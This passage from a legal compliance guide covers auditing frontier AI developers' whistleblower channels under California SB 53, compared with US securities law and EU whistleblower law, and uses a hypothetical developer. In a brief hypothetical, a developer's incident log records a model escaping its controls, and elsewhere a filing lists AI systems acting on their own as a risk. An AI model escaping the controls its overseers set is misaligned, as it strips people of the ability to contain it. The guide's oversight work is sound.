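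LawAI also notes that SB 53 doesn't expressly stop a company from trying to find out who reported, but there is a good argument that the ban is implied. The statute requires a process through which an employee "may anonymously disclose information", and employees don't have one if the company tries to identify the sender whenever it dislikes a report. An auditor who finds that a company searched laptop logs for a reporter's identity should record a failure and state that the finding depends on this reading. OpenAI's investigators may use the Integrity Line to ask an anonymous reporter for more information or a meeting, which is different because the reporter may refuse.

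Companies can reduce the risk by limiting who sees the original text and by asking the reporter which details are safe to pass on. They can also investigate through a routine review of all recent tests, so that nobody learns which test prompted it.

### Good faith and reasonable cause

Subdivision (e) requires only a good-faith belief to use the anonymous channel, but subdivision (a) protects employees from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief.

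Suppose a Larkmoor engineer hears a rumour that someone has switched off the filter that blocks answers about pathogens. She believes it and files an anonymous report without checking. She is entitled to use the channel, but a rumour is probably not reasonable cause. If Larkmoor works out who she is and dismisses her, she would therefore probably have no claim under subdivision (a) or under section 1102.5, which has the same standard.

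LawAI identified this gap, although the same analysis also says that SB 53 "clearly prohibits retaliation" against people who qualify to use the channel. The statute is better read as leaving the gap, since subdivision (e) doesn't mention retaliation. An employee's lawyer could still argue that a process isn't reasonable if people can lose their jobs for using it honestly. That argument might persuade a court to find fault with the process, but it is less likely to get the engineer her job back.

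A developer can close the gap by promising not to retaliate against anyone who reports honestly. OpenAI promises to protect "good faith" reports, but defines good faith as a "reasonable belief" that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs further attention. It treats a report as bad faith only if the reporter knows it is false or misleading. The engineer who heard a rumour at lunch falls between these definitions, because she is honest but her belief may not be reasonable. The part about safety concerns might still protect her, since it is easier to reasonably believe that a rumour needs attention than that it is true.

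Such promises may also be hard to enforce. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), warns that internal policies generally don't create enforceable rights unless they expressly do so and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. The auditor should therefore look for the promise in the contract as well. If it is in neither document, the auditor should record an observation rather than a failure, because the legislature left this gap in the law.

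### Records to ask for

| Evidence | What the auditor checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration and access records | Who can open reports, whether users must log in by name, what the vendor lets the company see | Staff can reach the form only through single sign-on |
| A test report | Whether it arrives, whether the sender can read a reply, what the handlers learn about the sender | The reply asks the sender to email Compliance for updates |
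| Case log | Dates of receipt, of every update and of closure, with the actions taken | A month with no update |
| Board papers | The disclosures and responses for each quarter, and who received them | A count of cases with no content |
| Recusal records | Whom each report accused, who decided to exclude them, which papers they received | The accused officer is on the distribution list |

Of the items here, only a test report shows whether the channel works from the employee's side. The auditor can arrange one with a single director, so that the case handlers don't know about it. A volunteer on an ordinary work laptop reports something plausible but harmless, and leaves the case open for at least five weeks so that the first monthly update falls due. Afterwards, the auditor asks the security team to try to identify the volunteer from records the team already holds. The director should be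 ready to step in if the company starts preparing an incident report to the state.

Case files need more care than the other records because an auditor who reads them might recognise the reporter. It is best to start with the log, without reading the reports themselves. The auditor can also use the channel to ask reporters whether they received their updates, though reporters are free to ignore the question.

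An export from the vendor's system is better evidence than Compliance's own spreadsheet, because the system timestamps each entry, while the spreadsheet's owner can fill in a missing month later.

### A Larkmoor case with two updates missing

On 10 February 2026, someone reports anonymously that Larkmoor left a failed biological-weapons test out of a release file.

| Date | Log entry | Monthly update due |
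|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Report received | |
| 12 February | Acknowledgement posted | |
| 10 March | "Two evaluators are reviewing the file. No action so far." | 10 March: met |
| | No entry | 10 April: missed |
| 8 May | "We have added the test to the file and are repeating it." | 10 May: met |
| | No entry | 10 June: missed |
| 25 June | Case closed, outcome posted | |

Larkmoor failed to provide monthly updates. The case was open for 135 days, long enough for four updates, but the log shows two. Counting the acknowledgement and the outcome would bring the total to four, but the acknowledgement contained no news and the outcome came 15 days after the June update was due. Larkmoor would still fail if "monthly" meant once in each calendar month and any message counted, because it posted nothing in April and the reporter heard nothing for 59 days.

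The auditor should also check when officers and directors received the report. Larkmoor's directors met on 5 February and 6 May, so they first saw it 85 days after it arrived. The company could say that it shares reports at every quarterly meeting, but officers and directors received nothing about this one before the first quarter ended on 31 March. Larkmoor could avoid this legal risk by circulating a paper at the end of each quarter, whether or not the board meets.

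An auditor can also look at whether the developer checked on arrival if each anonymous report described a critical safety incident. If a report did, the 15-day deadline for telling the Office of Emergency Services may have started when it arrived. CEB advises developers to make this check part of handling every complaint. If the log has no record of it, that suggests the people who read anonymous reports don't talk to the people who file incident reports.

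### What an empty log means

Many developers will have received few reports or none, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and covers a narrow subject. If Larkmoor's covered employees would send one report a year on average, and reports arrive independently, the chance of a year without a report is e⁻¹, or about 37%. The chance of three years in a row without a report is about 5%, so that would start to need an explanation.

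An anonymous channel may receive few reports because employees raise concerns openly. OpenAI tells staff that safety concerns are often best discussed in the normal course of research and launches, and if that works well, the anonymous channel should get little use. It is more worrying if employees don't know the channel exists, don't trust it, or tried it and found it broken. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a page from a campaign for developers to publish their policies, reports interviews in which a large share of insiders did not know or understand their company's system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or would make their working lives harder. AIWI doesn't give numbers, and people who talk to a whistleblower charity are probably more distrustful than their colleagues, so the interviews show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

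The same page cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US public companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This undermines the idea that an empty log is a good sign, but it doesn't prove that reports prevent fines, since a well-run company may have both more reports and fewer violations.

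The auditor can distinguish between some of the possible explanations for a lack of reports. The test report shows whether the channel works. To measure awareness, the AI Whistleblower Initiative has suggested a pass mark of 90% of a random sample of employees correctly answering 80% of non-trivial questions about their reporting options. California doesn't require such a test, but if a company has no reports and a poor score, its staff can't use the channel. A company with no reports should still tell its directors so in writing each quarter, so that an auditor can see whether the process has been abandoned.

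### What the developers have published

OpenAI has published the most about its internal reporting process. It says its Integrity Line, which is open around the clock, dates from April 2024. The current policy, dated 12 January 2026, is 13 pages long and puts the Compliance team in charge of the line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to give an update within 30 days.

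Those deadlines are in the part of the policy about misconduct. For "AI Safety Concerns", OpenAI promises to tell an anonymous reporter when the review is over, but it gives no dates and says the review is "not considered a formal investigation". A catastrophic danger that breaks no law would naturally be reported as a safety concern, yet subdivision (e) requires monthly updates on the investigation of such a report. OpenAI also lists breaches of its Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, as safety concerns. If that document is its framework under the TFAIA, a breach of it is also a violation of law, and employees can't easily tell which procedure applies.

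AIWI compared OpenAI's policy with SB 53 and found no explicit commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, or a separate procedure for cases involving senior leaders. These omissions don't prove a breach, because SB 53 requires the company to send the updates but does not require it to promise them in a public policy. AIWI accepts that OpenAI may do all this in practice. It also praised OpenAI for not restricting who may use the anonymous line.

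Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025 that covered only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), employees reported anonymously through software from the vendor NAVEX, and reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concerned that officer. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that a February 2026 revision added more channels and a way to make informal inquiries, and that a separate internal policy covers violations of law. That second policy isn't public. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes its anonymous channel as one for breaches of the scaling policy, so an auditor would need to confirm that employees can also use it to report dangers the scaling policy doesn't address.

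The other three had published no dedicated policy by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence:

- **Google DeepMind** relies publicly on Google's code of conduct, which lists reporting channels and prohibits retaliation.
- **Meta** summarises an internal complaints policy in its code of conduct and has an online reporting line. It told the institute that it was still developing a protocol for catastrophic risks, with anonymous reports.
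- **xAI** has stated that its employees may raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies. In the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), it answered that it had a policy but kept it private.

If Meta is a large frontier developer, it has had to provide its covered employees with an anonymous reporting process since 1 January 2026, but its new protocol was still unfinished five months later. Its existing reporting line might satisfy the law in the meantime, so the delay doesn't prove a breach. Meta said that all reports under the new protocol would ultimately go to its Chief AI Officer, among others, and mentioned no exception for reports about that officer.

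### What outside ratings can and cannot show

The Future of Life Institute scores each item on its whistleblowing checklist from 0 to 10. Its July 2026 averages can be compared with those in its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (November 2025).

| Developer | Average, November 2025 | Average, July 2026 | Two-way anonymity, July 2026 | Separate route for reports about executives, July 2026 |
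|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 10 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 | 0 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 0 | 10 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero may mean only that the company disclosed nothing, as with the index's scores for non-disparagement terms. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that only five of the nine companies in the index completed the survey, and xAI was not among them. Meta did complete it, and its average more than doubled. Some of that rise probably reflects better disclosure, since the institute counts survey answers as evidence. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, so it is not neutral.

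OpenAI's zero for two-way anonymity looks like a mistake. Under its policy, the Integrity Line lets the company communicate with reporters "while maintaining your anonymity", and AIWI had listed the feature as a strength of the 2024 version. A score of 10 would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. The institute also gives OpenAI full marks for having a separate route for reports about senior leaders, while AIWI found no explicit commitment to one. The institute had OpenAI's survey answers as well as the policy, which may explain the difference. Google did well in the index, largely on the basis of its own survey answers, but according to AIWI it was in the bottom three in a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems.

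Neither organisation found any developer that publishes results, such as how many reports it received, how it resolved them, or how many reporters later left. All nine companies scored zero for measuring effectiveness and for documenting cases securely. But Anthropic has committed to monitoring and to internal and external reviews, which AIWI called a first among frontier developers. Publishing results is common elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54% of 70 Dutch companies released whistleblowing statistics. Some AI companies have resisted publishing even their policies. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reported that one unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

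A published policy lets employees and outsiders hold a company to its promises, but it can't show that anyone posted the April update, that the directors read the report, or that the security team did not look at the laptop logs. Systems that no policy mentions can also expose reporters. One former insider told AIWI that managers were automatically notified when an employee took the company's training on whistleblowing. An auditor should ask who receives those attendance records, because a manager who sees them may guess who is about to report.

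## Comparing coverage with US securities law

A developer's agreements usually have to satisfy federal securities law as well as section 1107.1. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to obstruct people who want to report to the SEC. The rule protects far more people than SB 53 does and forbids some clauses that SB 53 allows. But it covers only possible breaches of securities law, so it doesn't help an engineer whose warning is unrelated to what the company tells investors.

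### The text of Rule 21F-17(a)

The rule took effect on 12 August 2011 and appears in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. It forbids "any action to impede an individual" from contacting the SEC's staff directly about a suspected breach of securities law. The only example it gives is enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement.

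The words "no person" in Rule 21F-17 cover private companies as well as public ones, and people who have no employees. Section 1107.1 covers only frontier developers, so a separate company that issues a developer's shares is subject to Rule 21F-17 but not to section 1107.1. After the SEC charged a broker-dealer and two investment advisers with impeding their own clients, the lawyer Bishop observed in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* that the rule could seemingly apply to anyone.

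"An individual" is equally broad and includes contractors, consultants, clients and people who left years ago, so most of the hard cases under SB 53 don't arise. At Larkmoor, an auditor checking agreements against section 1107.1 concentrates on the 310 people on the register. Under Rule 21F-17, the auditor doesn't need the register but has to consider all 2,400 employees and the contractors.

The securities rule covers "any action", whereas SB 53 lists four verbs and four kinds of instrument. The securities rule therefore reaches a threatening phone call, or a question in an exit interview that pressures someone to keep quiet. Developers also have less room to argue that an agreement predates the securities rule, because they signed almost all their current agreements after it took effect in August 2011.

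Rule 21F-17 uses the verb "impede", which is broader than "prevents", the verb in section 1107.1. Since its first case under the rule, the SEC has treated discouraging reports as enough for a violation. Under SB 53, an auditor who wants to fail a clause that discourages reporting has to argue that discouragement amounts to prevention.

In other respects the rule is narrower than SB 53. It protects only direct contact with the SEC's staff, so a clause that stopped an engineer from telling her manager or the California Attorney General about a fraud would not breach it. The rule also lets companies enforce confidentiality over certain information related to a lawyer's representation of a client. Section 1107.1(a) has no such exception, which could matter for the lawyers on Larkmoor's register.

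Under paragraph (b) of the rule, if an employee or director contacts the SEC first, its staff may speak to that person without the consent of the company's lawyer. A company policy that sends all contact with regulators through the legal department contradicts this unless it makes an exception for individuals who report on their own behalf.

### Clauses that have failed

The main cases involve five types of clause. The last column applies the section 1107.1 tests to the same wording, assuming that a covered employee signed it and that it affects protected reports.

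| Clause | Cases and penalties under Rule 21F-17 | Result under section 1107.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before speaking to outsiders | KBR, April 2015: $130,000 | Failure |
| Duty to tell the company about requests from agencies | Activision Blizzard, February 2023: $35 million, including another charge | Legal risk |
| Confidentiality without a sufficient exception for reports | D. E. Shaw, September 2023: $10 million; J.P. Morgan Securities, January 2024: $18 million | Failure |
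| Statement about complaints already made | D. E. Shaw, as above; Two Sigma, January 2025: settled with other charges | Failure if money depends on it; otherwise legal risk |
| Waiver of whistleblower awards | Monolith Resources, September 2023: $225,000; seven companies, September 2024: $19,500 to $1.3 million each; Foot Locker, May 2026: $148,000 | No breach |

KBR, an engineering company, had witnesses in internal investigations sign a form warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. The SEC (2015) found no apparent case in which KBR had stopped anyone from reporting, but charged the company because the wording might discourage people from doing so. Few document lists for an SB 53 audit would include such a form, but they should, because a developer investigating an anonymous safety report will interview covered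 employees and may ask them to sign one.

The video game company Activision Blizzard used separation agreements that required former employees to notify it of requests from government agencies, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2023). The $35 million penalty gives little indication of how much the company paid for that clause, because the settlement also covered its failure to collect information about workplace complaints for use in its disclosures to investors, according to the SEC's *Activision Blizzard to Pay $35 Million for Failing to Maintain Disclosure Controls* (2023).

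The investment firm D. E. Shaw forbade employees to give confidential information to third parties and made no exception for the SEC. The SEC (2023) found that the firm also withheld deferred pay from departing staff until they stated that they had filed no complaint with any government agency, so anyone who had filed one had to lie or lose the money. Under SB 53, the same demand would penalize an employee for making a protected report.

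According to Mondaq's *Employers Are Strongly Encouraged to Revisit Whistleblower Protection Language*, D. E. Shaw emailed its current employees in March 2017 that they could contact regulators without telling the firm, whatever their agreements said. It put similar wording in its code of ethics and handbook, but it didn't correct its employment agreements until April 2019 and was still correcting other agreements in June 2023. The firm paid $10 million even though its email expressly overrode the agreements, which many notices don't do. The case supports treating a contract as a failure under SB 53 even if the yearly notice contradicts it.

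The clause in J.P. Morgan Securities' settlements with clients let them answer the SEC's questions but not approach the agency first. An exception that covers only replies to an investigation is therefore too narrow. Two Sigma, another investment firm, had an exception for future complaints, but the SEC decided that this did not fix a statement about employees' past complaints, the National Law Review reports.

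### Waivers of whistleblower awards

The largest group of cases concerns agreements that make employees give up whistleblower awards. The SEC pays these awards to people whose information leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million. By statute, the award is 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects. A company that makes employees give it up can remove much of their reason to report, even if it leaves them entirely free to do so.

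From February 2020 to March 2023, Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company, used separation agreements that let former employees take part in government investigations but not recover money from them (quoted in the National Law Review). The SEC (2023) reduced the penalty to reflect the company's corrective steps, which included telling former employees that they could collect awards. Monolith is the most useful precedent for a frontier developer that has not yet listed its shares, because the SEC treated the company's private status as no defence.

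A year later, the SEC settled with seven public companies on the same day. According to Ceresney, June and Riewe's *Settled Actions Reiterate SEC's Broad Interpretation of Rule 21F-17(a) Whistleblower Impediments*, the agreements in every case expressly allowed people to file charges or take part in whistleblower programmes, but the SEC still objected to the clauses waiving whistleblower awards. Two of the seven, AppFolio and TransUnion, had put restrictive terms in agreements with consultants. Davis Polk's *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies* adds that the SEC objected to the confidentiality clauses in two companies' consulting agreements as well as to the waivers. SB 53 would not have protected those consultants.

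The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc.* (2026) shows how a company can miss some agreements when it removes a clause. About 148 departing employees of the shoe retailer signed waivers of whistleblower awards between July 2020 and June 2024. The SEC was not aware of anyone who had stayed silent because of the clause, or of any attempt to enforce it. Foot Locker began removing the clause in March 2024, before the SEC contacted it, but it used several templates and missed some of them for another three months. An auditor should therefore list every template in use before accepting a company's word that it has deleted a clause.

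Debevoise & Plimpton's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) calculates that Foot Locker paid $1,000 per agreement. The number of agreements also seems to explain most of the differences between the seven penalties of 2024. However, $1,000 is not a fixed rate, since D. E. Shaw and J.P. Morgan paid far more per agreement.

A clause waiving an employee's right to a whistleblower award probably doesn't breach section 1107.1, because SB 53 offers no reward for reporting catastrophic risk and the waiver doesn't prevent or punish reporting. An auditor who checked only the California statute would approve such a clause, even though these waivers have led to most of the recent federal cases.

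### How much weight the cases can bear

All these companies settled, usually without admitting or denying the findings, and the Foot Locker order states that its findings do not bind anyone else. The cases are good evidence of what the SEC thinks "impede" means, but a court might read the word more narrowly if a company litigated. They are weaker evidence of how section 1107.1 would be applied, because it uses a different verb and has different enforcers. Still, they show that a regulator can enforce an anti-silencing rule based on an agreement's wording alone, without finding that any employee was silenced.

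SEC enforcement has slowed. Debevoise & Plimpton report that the Foot Locker settlement was the first of its kind since January 2025, and the first under the SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins. The whistleblower law firm Outten & Golden says the agency's headcount fell 17% during fiscal 2025. Awards fell too, from $255 million in fiscal 2024 to just over $60 million, shared by 48 people. The Foot Locker case shows that the SEC still regards an unenforced clause as a violation, even if the risk of SEC action is now small. The auditor should record such a clause as a failure and leave the likelihood of enforcement to the company's lawyers.

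### Protection from retaliation

Rule 21F-17 covers obstacles to reporting. Employees who lose their jobs after reporting must instead rely on one of two federal statutes, depending on whom they told.

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids public companies from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a violation of SEC rules or federal law on shareholder fraud. Employees may report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The section also covers subsidiaries whose results appear in the public company's consolidated accounts. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Section 806 protects employees of a public company's private contractors. SB 53 doesn't cover staff at an outside firm that tests a publicly traded developer's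 models, but *Lawson* could help them if their own employer punishes them for reporting a fraud on the developer's shareholders.

An employee has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and may take the case to a federal court if the department has not decided it within 180 days of the complaint. The remedies are reinstatement, back pay with interest, and compensation for losses such as legal fees. Employees have to show that their report contributed to the employer's action against them, but the Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS* (2024) that they need not prove the employer meant to retaliate.

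The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is more generous because it allows an employee to sue in federal court without first going to the Department of Labor, and to recover double back pay. When the SEC (2011) adopted the whistleblower rules, it explained that the act bars employers from retaliating against people who give the SEC information about possible securities violations. The employee needs a "reasonable belief" that the information relates to such a violation, a standard already in the 2014 version of the rules (SEC, 2014).

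The SEC extended this protection to employees who had reported only inside their companies, until the Supreme Court ended that in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, told senior managers that he suspected securities violations, and the company dismissed him before he had told the SEC anything. The Court ruled unanimously against him because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC.

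Under the ruling, Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation does not cover employees who report only internally, which is the channel most companies prefer. Suppose a Larkmoor engineer reports internally that the company has misled investors about a safety test, and Larkmoor dismisses her the next day. She has no claim under Dodd-Frank, and she has a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley only if Larkmoor is a public company or otherwise falls within section 806. SB 53 treats an internal report to a listed recipient the same as a report to the Attorney General. A company policy may encourage internal reporting, but one that promises "the same legal protection whichever channel you choose" misstates federal law.

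Sarbanes-Oxley also requires the audit committee of a listed company to set up a channel for confidential, anonymous complaints from employees about questionable accounting or auditing. This channel resembles SB 53's internal process, but it is open to every employee, covers accounting rather than safety, and does not require monthly updates. A developer can run both on the same software, but the auditor should send a test report of each kind, because a safety report that the system classifies as an accounting complaint may never reach directors outside the audit committee.

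### Which developers are public companies

Three more frontier developers went public or took steps towards it in 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June, and Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic had filed its registration statement, the document that describes a company to prospective investors, on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork confidentially in June (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, has told staff that it will list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026).

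| Developer | Status, early December 2026 | Rule 21F-17 and Dodd-Frank | Sarbanes-Oxley section 806 | Audit-committee channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Meta, Microsoft | Public for years (Google through Alphabet) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, public since June 2026 | Yes | Yes, if SpaceX consolidates its accounts | Yes, at SpaceX |
| Anthropic | Public since November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
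| OpenAI | Private; confidential filing made | Yes | Not yet as a public company | Not yet |

A confidential draft registration statement does not make OpenAI a public company under section 806. That section applies once a company has registered its shares under the Securities Exchange Act or has to file regular reports with the SEC. Rule 21F-17 and Dodd-Frank apply whether or not a company is listed, because a private company that raises money from investors can defraud them too.

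For a newly public developer, the auditor should note the dates of the listing and of any dismissal. Someone whom Anthropic dismissed in September 2026 for an internal report about misleading investors could not have used Sarbanes-Oxley on the basis of the company's later listing, but someone dismissed for the same reason in December could. The auditor should also check that the audit committee's complaint channel was open from the first day of trading.

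A company going public normally has to attach its share plans and important executive contracts to its registration statement, so outsiders can check whether a breach of confidentiality cancels shares. But ordinary employees' confidentiality agreements usually stay private.

A lawsuit against xAI shows how much can depend on timing. Devin Kim, a former engineer, alleges that he repeatedly complained to supervisors that xAI was not putting safety first in developing its Grok chatbot. He says the company fired him in September 2025, before a planned presentation to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Section 1107.1 was not yet in force then, and xAI was private. Dodd-Frank doesn't cover complaints made only to supervisors. On those facts, Kim has to rely mainly on older state law. If the same events happened now, Sarbanes-Oxley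 could apply through SpaceX, but Kim would need a reasonable belief that xAI's conduct involved one of the frauds or breaches listed in section 806.

### When a safety concern is also a securities concern

Securities law applies to a dangerous model only if the danger makes something the company told investors false or misleading, or if the company breaks a specific SEC rule. A false or misleading statement must also be material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider the truth important.

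Suppose Larkmoor has sold shares to the public. The table shows how four concerns would fare.

| Concern | Section 1107.1(a) | Securities law |
|---|---|---|
| The filter that blocks answers about pathogens is off for one customer, and nothing Larkmoor has told investors is false | Covered as a danger | Probably not covered |
| Larkmoor tells investors that no released model has failed a biological-weapons test, but one has | Covered as a TFAIA violation, and perhaps as a danger | Covered |
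| A model's fraud has cost customers $300 million, and Larkmoor hides its likely liability from investors | Not covered | Covered |
| Larkmoor reports sales that it never made | Not covered | Covered |

Section 1102.5 would protect reports of the last two because they involve breaches of law, and section 1107.1(b) would bar a contract that prevented a covered employee from making those reports. The first row shows the main limit of securities law, which is that an employee may know of an enormous danger that falls outside the SEC's remit.

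The Supreme Court's decision in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) limits an employee's ability to argue that the company misled investors by failing to mention the danger. The Court held that pure silence does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the SEC's anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements. A company does violate it by telling a half-truth, such as describing its safety tests but leaving out the one that failed. The law on registration statements is stricter because investors can also sue over the omission of facts that the company had to include, so employees of recently listed developers have a somewhat stronger argument.

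General warnings in a securities filing make a vague complaint harder to sustain. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's registration statement lists AI systems acting on their own among the risks to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". A difference in emphasis is seldom a securities violation, so an employee would need a fact that contradicts a particular sentence in the filing.

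But a warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. The federal appeals court that covers California accepted this argument in a 2023 case about Facebook, which had warned investors that someone might misuse its users' data when it knew that Cambridge Analytica had already done so. If a developer warned that its models might escape their controls when its incident log already recorded an escape, an engineer who knew both facts could reasonably believe that the developer had violated securities law.

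In the Activision settlement, the SEC faulted the company for lacking procedures to collect workplace complaints and assess whether to disclose them to investors. A listed developer may have the same weakness if its safety reports never reach the people who write its disclosures, even if none of its public statements is false. It is uncertain whether today's SEC would bring such a case over AI safety, but an auditor can still ask who decides whether an internal safety report needs disclosure to investors, and record an observation if nobody does.

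Employees with evidence that a company misled investors can receive very large rewards. In April 2026, the SEC awarded more than $50 million to someone who had reported a company for misleading investors about the success of one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). SB 53 offers no reward, so an employee whose concern fits both laws has a financial reason to describe it as one about misleading investors. The SEC is also a "federal authority" under section 1107.1, so SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger to the SEC, even if the SEC decides that no securities violation occurred.

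### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged to the SEC that the company's agreements required employees to get permission to report and to give up whistleblower compensation. The SEC had already penalized other companies for such clauses, and one of them, Monolith, was private, as OpenAI was.

The exit release on its own gives the SEC a mixed case. Its consent requirement resembles KBR's, although the release also let former employees file charges with agencies. Its duty to give notice of an agency's order to disclose resembles Activision's clause. The financial waiver is harder to judge. The Foot Locker clause expressly waived any award resulting from a charge or proceeding, but OpenAI's waiver covered money from claims that an agency pursued on an employee's behalf. OpenAI could argue that a whistleblower award is different because it is a payment for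 information. An ordinary employee might not notice that difference, which favours the whistleblowers because the SEC's rule prohibits impeding people from reporting.

Public records show no SEC action against OpenAI over the complaint, and the company was not part of the seven settlements of September 2024. This does not mean the agreements are lawful, because the SEC investigates in private and often does not announce that it has dropped a matter. If more than 500 people signed the release, as one estimate suggests, a penalty at Foot Locker's rate would be a little over $500,000, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. The publicity in May 2024 changed OpenAI's exit paperwork faster than any known SEC action.

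### One exception for both laws

An agreement corrected to satisfy the SEC does not necessarily comply with SB 53, though companies may assume it does. KBR's corrected form told employees that they could report possible violations to the SEC and other federal agencies without approval. That wording passes at most one of the eight statements that test an agreement against subdivision (a), the one on telling a federal authority about a TFAIA violation. It does not cover reports to the Attorney General, managers or covered colleagues, or reports of dangers that involve no violation of law.

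The broader exception suggested earlier for SB 53, which covers safety dangers and any breach of law, comes closer to satisfying both. It needs an addition for the SEC:

> You may keep any reward a government agency pays you for information. You do not have to tell us whether you have ever made a report.

The developer should also delete any waiver of whistleblower awards or statement about past complaints elsewhere in the agreement, since the SEC has refused to accept a general exception as a fix for either one. Agreements with contractors and consultants need the same wording, even though SB 53 doesn't cover those workers.

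### The two regimes side by side

| | Section 1107.1 | US securities law |
|---|---|---|
| Person protected | Covered employees of frontier developers | Rule 21F-17: any individual. Dodd-Frank: employees who have reported to the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley: employees of public companies, their consolidated subsidiaries and their contractors |
| Subject | Catastrophic dangers and TFAIA violations; for contracts, also any breach of law that section 1102.5 covers | Possible securities violations; Sarbanes-Oxley adds mail, wire and bank fraud |
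| Recipient | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues who can act; for contracts, also section 1102.5's recipients | Rule 21F-17 and Dodd-Frank: the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley: federal agencies, Congress, supervisors, and colleagues who can investigate |
| Standard of belief | Reasonable cause; good faith for the anonymous channel | Rule 21F-17 states none. Reasonable belief for protection from retaliation |
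| Forbidden conduct | Rules, policies and contracts that prevent or punish protected reports; retaliation | Any action that impedes contact with the SEC; retaliation |
| Reward | None | 10% to 30% of the money collected, if sanctions exceed $1 million |
| Remedy | The employee can sue, including for an injunction | The SEC can fine whoever impedes a report. Employees can seek reinstatement and back pay, which Dodd-Frank doubles |

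## Comparing coverage with EU whistleblower law

Frontier developers employ people in Europe, often under the same confidentiality agreement as their colleagues in San Francisco. In EU countries, that agreement must comply with national laws based on the EU Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. The Directive protects many more kinds of people than SB 53, and sometimes protects them when they go to the press. But it covers only breaches of EU law, so an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may have to rely on a national law with broader protections.

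### What the Directive requires

An EU directive normally binds countries, not companies, so each member state has to pass a national law that achieves what the directive prescribes. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) gave member states until 17 December 2021 to do so, and allows them to protect whistleblowers more than it requires.

The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work. Besides employees, this includes:

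- self-employed contractors, and anyone working under the direction of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier;
- shareholders, directors, volunteers and trainees;
- former workers;
- job applicants who learn of the breach during recruitment.

EU law extends protection from retaliation to colleagues who help someone report, to relatives and co-workers who could suffer for it at work, and to companies that the person reporting owns or works for. An auditor who starts from the SB 53 register would miss most of these people. For example, the auditor would not find the confidentiality agreement that a candidate in Dublin signs before an interview.

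Reports must concern breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety, public health, consumer protection, personal data and network security. An act that defeats the purpose of a rule can count as a breach even if it isn't strictly unlawful. An example might be splitting a training run between two subsidiaries so that neither appears to reach a regulatory threshold. The Directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen and attempts to hide a breach.

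To be protected, a whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. Someone who makes a reasonable mistake on either point is still protected. This standard is close to SB 53's "reasonable cause". Member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

Under EU law, every private legal entity with 50 or more workers must have a secure internal reporting channel. The entity must acknowledge a report within seven days and assign an impartial person or department to follow it up. Within three months of the acknowledgement, it must tell the whistleblower what it has done or plans to do, and why.

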